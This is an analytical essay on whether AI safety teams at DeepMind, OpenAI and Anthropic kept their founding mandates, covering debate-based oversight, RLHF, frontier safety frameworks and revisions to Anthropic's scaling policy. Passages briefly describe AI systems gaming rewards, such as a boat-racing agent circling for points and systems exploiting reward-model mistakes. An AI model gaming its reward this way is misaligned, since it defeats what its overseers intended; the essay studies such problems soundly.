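A team can keep its name and sponsor while working on something entirely different, so its research topics are a better test of whether its original mandate survived. The table compares the team's early work, and some later additions, with what Shah and colleagues reported in 2024.

| Line of research | When it began | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI through human judgment | 2017–2018, with preferences and reward modeling | Continued as "amplified oversight", one of three main bets |
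| How a system's incentives shape its behavior | By 2019, with causal diagrams | Continued as a long-running line |
| Systems that pursue the wrong goal | 2017, with the gridworlds | Continued, with more work planned |
| Learning not to avoid interruption | 2016 | Absent from the account |
| Tests in tiny simulated worlds | 2017 | Absent; the team now tested real models |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Mostly after 2020 | One of three main bets |
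| Dangerous capability tests | 2023 | Part of the third main bet, frontier safety |
| Science of deep learning | About 2023 | Dropped |

The team was still working on most of its early problems but had dropped most of its early methods. This is roughly what one would expect of a research team that had kept its mandate, since language models had replaced the small game-playing systems used in the first papers. The interruption work is harder to judge. The 2024 account covers only recent papers, and a line of research can be missing from it because the researchers consider the main question answered.

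Amplified oversight shows the continuity best. It aims to help a person supervising an AI system understand a given output as well as if they knew every reason behind it. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them. Debate is meant to make lies easier to spot, because a capable opponent can point them out. The team took the method from researchers at OpenAI, who had proposed it in 2018, but it addresses the problem that reward modeling had left open, which is how people can judge work they could not do themselves.

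The team's own results with debate were disappointing. In one set of tests, the debaters had information that the judges lacked. In theory, judges who listened to the debate should have done about as well as judges who could read the information directly, but they did significantly worse. In other tests, where everyone had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. Stronger debaters also did little to improve judges' accuracy. The researchers thought the debaters' arguments were quite good and the judges were the problem, so they planned to continue the work and train better judges.

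The team's more recent work on the science of deep learning tried to understand training itself, including why a network sometimes performs much better on new examples long after it has learned its training examples almost perfectly. The team found an explanation that correctly predicted several new effects, but decided not to invest more because the work had mostly not led to better safety methods. By contrast, it kept a line of research descended from its early years after a run of poor results.

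That is what imprinting predicts, but a simpler explanation is that the researchers think supervision is essential to alignment and the science of deep learning is optional. Someone who joined in 2024 knowing nothing of the team's past might well have made the same choice. The comparison would be stronger evidence of imprinting if the team had kept an old line of research that its current members thought unimportant, and there is no sign of that. Interpretability also became one of the largest lines despite having little place in the early program, so the first agenda did not keep new lines of research out.

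The team also kept publishing. It released a large set of tools for looking inside Google's smaller open models and took part in mentoring programs for outside students. The habit of publishing probably came from the company as a whole, since early DeepMind published a great deal of research of every kind.

### The merger with Google Brain and a new set of rules

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Fortune (2023) described the merger as Google's latest effort to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, whose central task soon became building Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot. A merger is an outside event that can open a new sensitive period. This one put the technical team under pressure because a laboratory known for games and science now had to release products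 against strong competition.

At this point Google placed the team in a larger safety and alignment organization under Dragan, though it could easily have ended the team's research mandate and reassigned its members to making Gemini behave well. A separate group in that organization, Gemini Safety, handled safety training for current models, and another studied how to align AI with people who hold different values. Google largely added the new product work alongside the old research rather than replacing it, which resembles the layering that De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips saw in the social venture they studied.

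The technical team took on one major new duty when its frontier safety group became responsible for the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's written rules on dangerous model capabilities, first published in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm if Google added no further safeguards. The team tests how close a model is to those points, and the company is then supposed to apply matching protections. In 2024 the team was still working out which protections each level should require.

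Most developers' frameworks covered few products, but Google puts its models into many, so getting the rules adopted meant negotiating with people far outside DeepMind. Shah and colleagues said they were pleased that a small team had led the strategy for all of Google, and that this showed such rules could work in a large technology company as well as in a start-up. This was a substantial gain in influence for a group that began with papers about theoretical agents. It is also some evidence against the idea that a team's first hires fix what colleagues will accept from it.

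The rules were weaker than that achievement might suggest. Outside critics had pointed out that the framework contained no commitments, and the team agreed, arguing that the science was too young for firm promises and that doing the work mattered more than promising to do it. The team had tested Gemini 1.5 and judged that the results ruled out extreme risk with high confidence. It had also tested Gemini 1.0 and an open model, Gemma 2. These tests show that the team had access to the models and published what it found, but not what would have happened after a bad result, because the team reported none that called for stopping a release.

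Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro later missed several release dates in 2026. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed a failure to prioritize coding ability, and some company sources blamed low morale. Nobody attributed the delays to a safety objection, so they do not settle the matter either.

Legg could also influence decisions as leader of the company's internal AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind, 2025), which studies risks and recommends safety measures. The council is the closest existing body to the oversight board the founders had wanted, but its members work for the company and it can only make recommendations.

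### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

At the end of August 2026, news reports said Google was about to move a safety group out of DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the group had roughly 90 people and that the move was part of a wider reorganization in early September. The reports concerned the AI responsibility team, not the technical team that Legg sponsored, although the headline calls it the "AI safety team."

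The two groups did some related work. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, the responsibility team's duties included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Its new division, global affairs, handles lobbying and public policy.

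Some members objected to the move because they feared losing independence and expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. Researchers who do not know what a new model can do, or how its developers trained it, may not know which questions to ask about it. Some members were worried enough to request transfers to research teams that would remain in DeepMind, but Google refused.

Google denied that its safety programs would suffer. It said that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This could be true, since a team in a central division might reach products that DeepMind does not control, and the technical team had already found that safety rules for Google require cooperation from many departments. But Google's reply does not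 address the objection about access to the developers. Two years earlier, the company had made the opposite argument when it moved Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, Google said the move was meant to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled".

The move is the clearest case at DeepMind of a company overturning a team's reporting line, so it is directly relevant to the prediction that such changes lead to departures and loss of function. The objections and transfer requests fit the prediction of departures, and the requests suggest that some people cared more about staying near the models than staying with their colleagues. But requesting a transfer is not the same as resigning, and the move is too recent to tell whether the team's tests have become worse. A fair check would compare what the team tested and how early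 it saw each model before and after September 2026, and count how many of its longest-serving members had left.

The team also had no single clear origin for the move to overturn. DeepMind had an ethics research group from 2017, and in 2024 Google added people from elsewhere. If the responsibility team includes staff from both, its members may have joined with different ideas of its purpose.

### A new leader and three resignations

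The reorganization came after Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on August 5, 2026 to become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over day-to-day leadership as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis kept an advisory role and, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), would continue to work with Pichai on AGI strategy.

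Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, presented the change as a chance for Hassabis to concentrate on larger questions. Some staff saw a loss of independence. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that they noticed Kavukcuoglu's title was lower than Hassabis's title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu also works in California, and Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, describes a shift of leadership away from London. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

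It is also unclear how much changed that day. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argues that Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. One engineer told Nolan that the company had been gradually moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. If they are right, the announcement confirmed a transfer of power that had already happened, and August 2026 is a poor starting point for measuring its effects. Kavukcuoglu had also spent 13 years at DeepMind and was already familiar with its habits.

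In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu said the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and that the company had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". The priority was a clear path to delivering the planned Gemini models. It is unclear from the memo whether this would leave a safety team with less time to test each model.

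Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the AI safety team, resigned in June, before any of these changes. Turner cited the Pentagon deal as the trigger and described months of arguing against it inside the company, including trying to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. More than 580 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider the deal, and in May a group of London staff began campaigning for union recognition. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through a British conciliation service. Without an outside board, employees who objected to a decision had to rely on petitions, a union or resignation.

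Two other safety researchers, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, also left DeepMind in 2026. Their reasons differed from Turner's and from each other's, so the three departures should not count as a joint protest against the Pentagon deal. The departures are also not evidence that Google had dismantled the technical team.

Turner's case resembles what Baron and colleagues found in young Silicon Valley firms that changed the understanding on which people had joined. Google still had its public pledge on weapons when Turner arrived, and later dropped it. But that change concerned the company's customers, not the safety team's work, which had continued. Turner was also a fairly recent recruit, whereas the longest-serving employees were the most likely to leave the Silicon Valley firms.

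Researchers were leaving other parts of DeepMind as well. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving for several reasons, including frustration at being behind and the chance to get rich at companies about to go public. With so many people leaving for such reasons, a few resignations from the safety team are not enough to show that it had a separate problem. Showing that would require knowing what share of each group left and how long those people had been there.

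### Its origins or its sponsor

The technical team fits well with the prediction that a first mandate survives changes of staff. It kept working on the same central problems after Leike left, under leaders who had not founded it, and through a merger that pushed the rest of the company toward products. Inertia alone does not easily explain this, because the team readily changed its methods and took on new work.

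However, Legg was there the whole time. He helped write the early papers, was the team's executive sponsor in 2024 and still held the title of Chief AGI Scientist in September 2026. A sponsor who wants the same research every year can produce the same continuity as an imprint, even if the earlier arrangements have no lasting effect. The team never had its original mandate without Legg's protection, so this case cannot separate the two explanations.

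The failed boards offer a little evidence about what keeps a safety arrangement alive. Hassabis and Legg supported outside oversight too, and both stayed at DeepMind while it failed, so committed founders were not enough. An early formal commitment was not enough either, since the ethics board was part of the terms of sale and had a stronger formal basis than the research team did two years later. The board and the team differed most in what they required of Google. An effective board would have taken decisions away from Google, while the team required some salaries and computing power and produced work that Google could use. The 2014 weapons condition fits this pattern, because Google gave it up once keeping it meant refusing a government customer.

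The technical safety team may have lasted partly because its first mandate was limited to research and advice, which gave no executive a strong reason to close it. That mandate may be an imprint of the team's founding, but a profit-seeking parent company would probably tolerate it under any leadership. A stronger test would be a case in which the team tried to stop a release that Google badly wanted.

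The responsibility and technical safety teams can be compared within a single year. Google moved the responsibility team out of DeepMind, and none of the reports of the reorganization describe the technical team moving with it. The technical team had an older and clearer mandate, which supports the view that founding conditions matter. But it also had a founder as its sponsor and worked on a subject closer to model development, and either could explain the different treatment. The responsibility team's move also came a month after Hassabis stepped back, as one would expect if current leadership mattered most.

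Legg's position may be changing. In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays and debate about AGI, with Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika as directors. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reports that Legg is its managing editor and that its first publications include work on the transparency of models' reasoning, which is close to the technical team's subject. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that Legg called a proposal to slow the release of frontier models "worth considering". But the institute states that its essays are not Google's official view, and editing them gives Legg no authority over a release. If this work gradually replaces his role inside the company, the technical team will have to keep its staff and its access to models without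 Legg, who has been its sponsor since its early years.

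## OpenAI's first safety researchers, 2016 to 2021

OpenAI's first safety group is a better test than DeepMind's of what lasts after the founders leave. The two people who started it had both left by early 2021, but a training method they helped develop later became central to ChatGPT.

### Who came first and what they had to do

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company with $1 billion in pledges. It named a research director, a chief technology officer and seven other founding members, but no head of safety. It strongly encouraged its researchers to publish. The announcement mentioned safety mainly as a limit on sharing. In the copy that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that day, OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI's website now omits "safely" from that sentence, though this may have been only a stylistic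 edit.

The first two safety researchers arrived in 2016. In *Team update*, Brockman introduced Paul Christiano as a doctoral student at Berkeley who had written extensively about AI safety. Christiano began as an intern and had joined full-time by January 2017. Dario Amodei, who had a doctorate in physics and had worked on speech recognition, came from Google in the summer of 2016.

OpenAI's first safety researchers already had a research agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), published in June 2016 while Amodei was still at Google, used an imaginary cleaning robot to describe five ways an AI system could cause accidents. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. It can't ask people about every object it might throw away. It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens, or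 work on a factory floor using habits it learned in an office. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that researchers could test on the systems of the day. OpenAI therefore got much of its safety team's mandate by hiring the people who had written it, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the mandate from that of the first hires.

In July 2017, Amodei said in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin 2017) that the safety team was himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. OpenAI had about 55 staff. Most of them thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. Amodei hoped to persuade them with results they would recognize as good machine learning, and he held safety candidates to the same technical standard as everyone else. This probably helped the group's standing, and it also meant its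 members could easily move to other work.

Christiano reported to Amodei, and the group also had a supporter on OpenAI's board. In March 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other member. Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This gave the researchers an unusually direct route to the board, but it depended on a few personal relationships.

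OpenAI did not say publicly that the group could stop or delay a release. This mattered little in 2017, when the company sold nothing and its releases were usually papers or free software. Christiano did not get a formal role in overseeing OpenAI's safety practices until September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and its safety committee.

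### Training a system on people's judgments

The group's best-known work addressed the problem of AI systems that score well without doing the intended task, like a cleaning robot that hides the mess. Amodei had seen a real example in a boat-racing game, where an AI system scored more points by circling a lagoon full of targets than it would have by finishing the race. As in DeepMind's gridworlds, the score did not measure what the designers wanted.

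In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people judge the behavior instead. His co-authors included Amodei, recent OpenAI hire Tom Brown, and three DeepMind researchers: Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg. Their method repeats three steps.

1. The system tries things out in a game or simulation. A person watches two clips of its behavior, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
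2. A second network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that the scores predict which one people will pick.
3. The system trains to earn high scores from the reward model. Its behavior changes, and people compare new clips.

If two clips have total scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 88%. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in the same way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

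The method was practical because it needed little human feedback. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify in code. They had to keep giving feedback throughout training, because otherwise the system could learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

Christiano and colleagues scaled up an existing approach. Other researchers had been training systems on human comparisons or ratings since at least 2011, mostly in much simpler settings. Somebody else would probably have scaled it up eventually, so the group's contribution was partly to do so early, and at OpenAI.

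### The same people build language models

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language almost immediately. He and Alec Radford, who later laid the groundwork for OpenAI's GPT models, built a prototype in mid-2017, but the language models of the time were too weak. Geoffrey Irving, who joined that year, started a larger team in 2018 to train language models on human feedback. The team built much of its software while colleagues were building GPT-2, and finished its first project in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team and improved the method on text summarization.

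Safety researchers also helped to build OpenAI's models. Brown became the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI (2020) credited Amodei with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and with setting its research direction alongside Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

*The Wall Street Journal* described Amodei's rise in an account republished by To Vima. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, left in early 2018, and Sam Altman took his place. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, would not be in charge. Amodei became research director. He asked for a promotion in 2019 and became vice president of research, reporting directly to Altman. He had enough authority to keep Brockman off the language project.

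Amodei now had far more influence over what OpenAI trained than he could have had as head of a three-person safety team. But that influence came with his job as a research executive, so a later head of safety could not inherit it.

His promotion also put a leading safety researcher in charge of making models more capable. Building powerful models was part of the group's founding strategy. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that OpenAI believed safety researchers had to be at the forefront of AI, partly so that they could put their methods into the final system. OpenAI made the same argument in its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, argues that OpenAI and other developers twisted the idea of alignment research toward boosting capabilities.

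### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delays gave outside researchers time to study how people might abuse the model and how to detect its output. Many machine learning researchers criticized the decision, some because they thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract attention.

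The staged release of GPT-2 broke with OpenAI's openness of 2015, but OpenAI had already said in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Withholding the model was therefore company policy, and probably not a habit of the safety team.

OpenAI did not keep staged release in its original form. It never published GPT-3's weights. In 2020 it began selling access to the model through an online service, its first commercial product, which let it monitor how customers used the model and cut off abusers. This was arguably a stricter safeguard than a staged release, but it also brought in revenue and kept the model away from competitors. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, anyone in a supported country could sign up on the first day. OpenAI had kept the GPT-2 policy of secrecy about its best models, which suited its business, but had largely given up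 the months of waiting.

### Why they left

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI announced that Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The project became Anthropic. Those who left included Daniela Amodei, Brown, policy head Jack Clark, and interpretability lead Chris Olah. Christiano announced his departure a month later, but went back to theoretical research instead of joining them.

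The reasons people gave only partly agree. The Information reports that Amodei and others thought OpenAI was commercializing its technology too quickly. In a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei contrasted companies that mainly sell products with companies that work for the public good, and said the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Altman gave a more personal explanation in 2026, saying that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

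The timing of the departures gives some support to the prediction that people leave when a company overturns its founding arrangements. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, took $1 billion from Microsoft that summer, and launched its first product a few months before the departures. Several of those who left had joined in 2016, and most of those who left the Silicon Valley firms after such changes were also long-serving employees.

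But the quarrels predated the products. According to the *Journal*, Amodei was horrified in 2017 when OpenAI dismissed between 10% and 20% of its staff after Musk asked for a list of what each person had contributed. Later that year he considered quitting over Brockman's idea of selling AGI to governments, including those of Russia and China. When Altman asked him to stay in 2020, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman, and a slower commercial strategy would not have met either condition.

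The human feedback team kept more of its members through the split than one might expect. Of the seven it had at the end of 2020, four were still at OpenAI in mid-2022 and none had gone to Anthropic. Its new head, Leike, arrived from DeepMind in January 2021 and took over a working team with its own software. By 2022 about 30 people at OpenAI were doing alignment research, compared with about 100 working on capabilities. Leike did not get Amodei's place in the hierarchy. OpenAI gave executive responsibility for safety to Mira Murati, whose new job also covered research, products and partnerships.

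### What outlasted the first group

In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its scores to train the main model further. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with much the same method.

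By then, Leike was the only one of the 2017 paper's six authors who worked at OpenAI. The method had outlasted most of its first developers there, which fits the fourth prediction. But OpenAI had replaced one of the method's inventors with another, and some of Christiano's team had stayed to develop it for products. The evidence would be stronger if strangers had kept the method going from written instructions.

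A more serious objection is that OpenAI kept reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because it made better products. Christiano and his critics argued about its commercial value in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his defense of the work. One critic called RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion in extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well, and that people were mostly reacting to a chatbot they could easily try.

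If Christiano was right, OpenAI had a cheaper alternative and probably chose human feedback in large part because people there already knew how to use it. If the critic was right, the method's origin explains less. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023 and which outsiders guessed had received only the simpler training. That is thin evidence, but other developers with no tie to the first group soon adopted human feedback too, which suggests that by 2023 it was useful enough to keep regardless of its origin. Usefulness explains less about why OpenAI funded the work before 2020, when it had no product to improve.

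On the whole, the method that helped to sell models did better than the group's other lines of research, which had less obvious commercial value. Most interpretability work at OpenAI stopped after Olah left. Debate, which Irving had helped to invent, became a major project at DeepMind after he moved there. But Leike's team continued to study how AI could help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone, a problem that Christiano had cared about from the start, even though it was not yet delaying any product.

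In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei argued that the most valuable safety research is also useful for solving present-day problems. A first head of safety who preferred pure theory might have left OpenAI with no safety methods it wanted to sell. The choice of first head may therefore have determined which methods were available when the company began to look for products, even if OpenAI then chose which ones to keep based on their commercial value.

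A rule that could require OpenAI to give up a great deal is a harder test of whether founding conditions persist. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it. Tech Brew reports that Amodei's notes show him arguing for this clause. The promise remained OpenAI's stated policy for more than five years after he left, but OpenAI never acted on it, so keeping it required no sacrifice. In April 2026, with several companies racing to build AGI, OpenAI published new principles that, as Euronews (2026) reported, no longer included the promise.

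## Anthropic: a company founded by former OpenAI staff

The group that left OpenAI with Dario Amodei at the end of 2020 founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Safety was a founding aim of the whole company, so its first safety researchers did not have to win over skeptical colleagues, as Amodei and Christiano had at OpenAI in 2017. They also had no parent company that could block their plans, as Alphabet did at DeepMind. If founding conditions last anywhere in the AI industry, they should last at Anthropic. But the founders still run the company, so what looks like the influence of its founding may just be their current preferences.

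### The founders and their first hires

Dario Amodei became chief executive and his sister Daniela, formerly OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, became president. inter.capital lists the other five co-founders as Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Kaplan and McCandlish had worked with Dario Amodei on scaling laws, which predict how much a language model will improve if it is made larger and trained on more data.

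Some of the co-founders were friends before they were colleagues. Kaplan had been a physics professor for about six years. In a conversation among them that Anthropic published in December 2024, he said he took up AI because he was bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Amodei had shown him result after result until he agreed that AI models were very general.

Several of the first hires came from OpenAI too, including the philosopher Amanda Askell and the researchers Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Benjamin Mann. Anthropic therefore started with people who already knew how to train a large language model and how to work together. Most start-ups have to build that kind of unwritten knowledge in their first year.

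The founders say they hired for character as well as skill. Daniela Amodei attributes the company's cohesion to "low ego," according to TeamDay's *Inside Anthropic*. In February 2026, Fortune quoted her brother as saying he can speak to staff without a filter because the company tries to hire people it trusts. This is close to the commitment model in the Stanford study, a model that might discourage employees from telling colleagues that a product is not ready. Anthropic's shared culture includes worrying about safety, so that objection may be easier to raise there than elsewhere. Employees probably find it harder to object to beliefs everyone accepted on joining, such as the belief that a safety-minded company should build frontier models at all.

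### What they copied from OpenAI and what they changed

Outside accounts, such as one in Fortune, usually describe the founding as partly a protest against OpenAI's commercial turn. Daniela Amodei told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something". Both accounts can be true, and either way the founders had firm opinions about which of OpenAI's practices to keep.

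The management researchers Yeonsin Ahn and Henrich Greve found that start-up founders tend to pass on more of a former employer's culture the longer they worked there. Dario Amodei had spent more than four years at OpenAI, which was only five years old when he left. Their finding suggests he would have passed on much of OpenAI's culture. But he had also directed OpenAI's research, so some of what Anthropic seems to have inherited from OpenAI may have started as Amodei's own way of working.

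Anthropic's clearest inheritance from OpenAI is the belief that safety researchers need to work on the most powerful models. Amodei defended it in 2017 as OpenAI's view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still defends it as part of a "race to the top," in which a company with good safety practices attracts employees and customers, and its rivals copy the practices to compete. He tells recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

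The founders also brought with them the method of training models on human feedback. One of the company's first papers, in December 2021, described an assistant that should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". The same words appear in the title of a February 2024 talk by Daniela Amodei, Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI*, and among the company values in Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*. Anthropic continued to use the training method as well as the slogan.

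Anthropic broke more sharply with OpenAI over products and power. It had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. Its reluctance to be first did not last once the market existed. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the co-founders also divided the company fairly evenly among themselves. The even split looks like a reaction to years of quarrels at OpenAI over who should be in charge of whom, although plenty of start-ups with no such history do the same. The split also meant that, years later, the founders needed a special share to keep control of the company because each of them owned little of it.

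### Interpretability and alignment research

Olah's interpretability research is an unusually good comparison because most such work at OpenAI stopped after he left, while at Anthropic it grew. The group's first major paper, in December 2021, examined how the components of very small language models passed information to one another. In 2022 the group studied why single neurons are hard to interpret. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The researchers then trained a second network to separate these overlapping patterns into "features," each of which ideally stands for one concept. They did this for a tiny model in October 2023 and found millions of features in a commercial Claude model in May 2024.

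The safeguards planned in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include regular assessments of Claude's behavior that draw on interpretability. The survival of interpretability at Anthropic is better evidence of persistence than the survival of human feedback at OpenAI, because interpretability had little obvious commercial use in its first years and Anthropic kept paying for it. However, Olah, who led the work, went from being an employee at OpenAI to one of seven owners at Anthropic, so the work may have survived because he could protect it. Legg's presence raises the same doubt about DeepMind's technical team.

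Anthropic's alignment research also developed from the founders' earlier work. In December 2022 the company introduced Constitutional AI, a variation on learning from human preferences. The model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a written list of principles and revises it. Later in training, an AI system compares pairs of answers using the same principles, a job people did in the 2017 method. Anthropic still trains Claude on a published constitution, though it has rewritten the text. Leike, the former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined in May 2024, so the alignment group has at least one senior leader who was not a founder.

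The research also informs decisions about models, at least on paper. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned AI on a series of claims, for example that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. One claim relies on the company's experience with training processes that researchers had designed to produce bad behavior. This gives alignment researchers a role that few safety teams have had, but they also help supply the argument for going ahead. The report does not show how often their findings have changed a decision.

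### The Responsible Scaling Policy and its revisions

Anthropic announced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, more than two years after its founding, when it had just begun to sell Claude. The announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired the policy. ARC Evals tested models for dangerous abilities and belonged to the research center that Christiano had started after leaving OpenAI, so the policy came partly from the same circle of people as Anthropic's founders.

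The first version of the policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each with stricter protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model's abilities outpaced the protections for its level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company keeps a public log of later changes.

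| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 19, 2023 | Promised to pause or delay if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Kept that promise; doubled the interval between full tests to six months; replaced preset tests with a broader argument for safety; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Added a weapons threshold; dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
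| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Widened the group of company insiders whom security need not be able to stop |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Dropped the general promise to pause; added published safety goals, Risk Reports and some outside review |
| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
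| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again; required only 200 or more employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, to see full Risk Reports |

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

The 2024 revision came with a list of cases in which Anthropic had not fully met its own rules. One round of tests had finished three days late, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic responded by relaxing both requirements in the new version. Its reasons were sensible, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. Version 2.2 narrowed the security requirement in the same month that Anthropic first put the third level of safeguards into effect.

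These changes left the policy's central promise in place. Anthropic still described the 2024 version as a commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It might have kept the promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would betray the policy's purpose. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Kaplan told *TIME* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The article also reports that Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

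Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic has to match them. Anthropic says it is preparing for a race in which at least one serious rival has weak safeguards, and neither situation covers that.

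Much of the surrounding procedure remained. The company still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions on training and release, and staff can still report violations anonymously. It promises to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Some rules became stricter. The board and the Trust must both approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks. The new public goals are not binding, but the company has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early.

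The fourth prediction, that written rules outlast the units that made them, fits Anthropic poorly. The rule that could have been most burdensome to the company lasted less than two and a half years, and Anthropic dropped it because of competition while its founders were still in charge. Reporting duties and testing procedures, which were much less burdensome, lasted longer.

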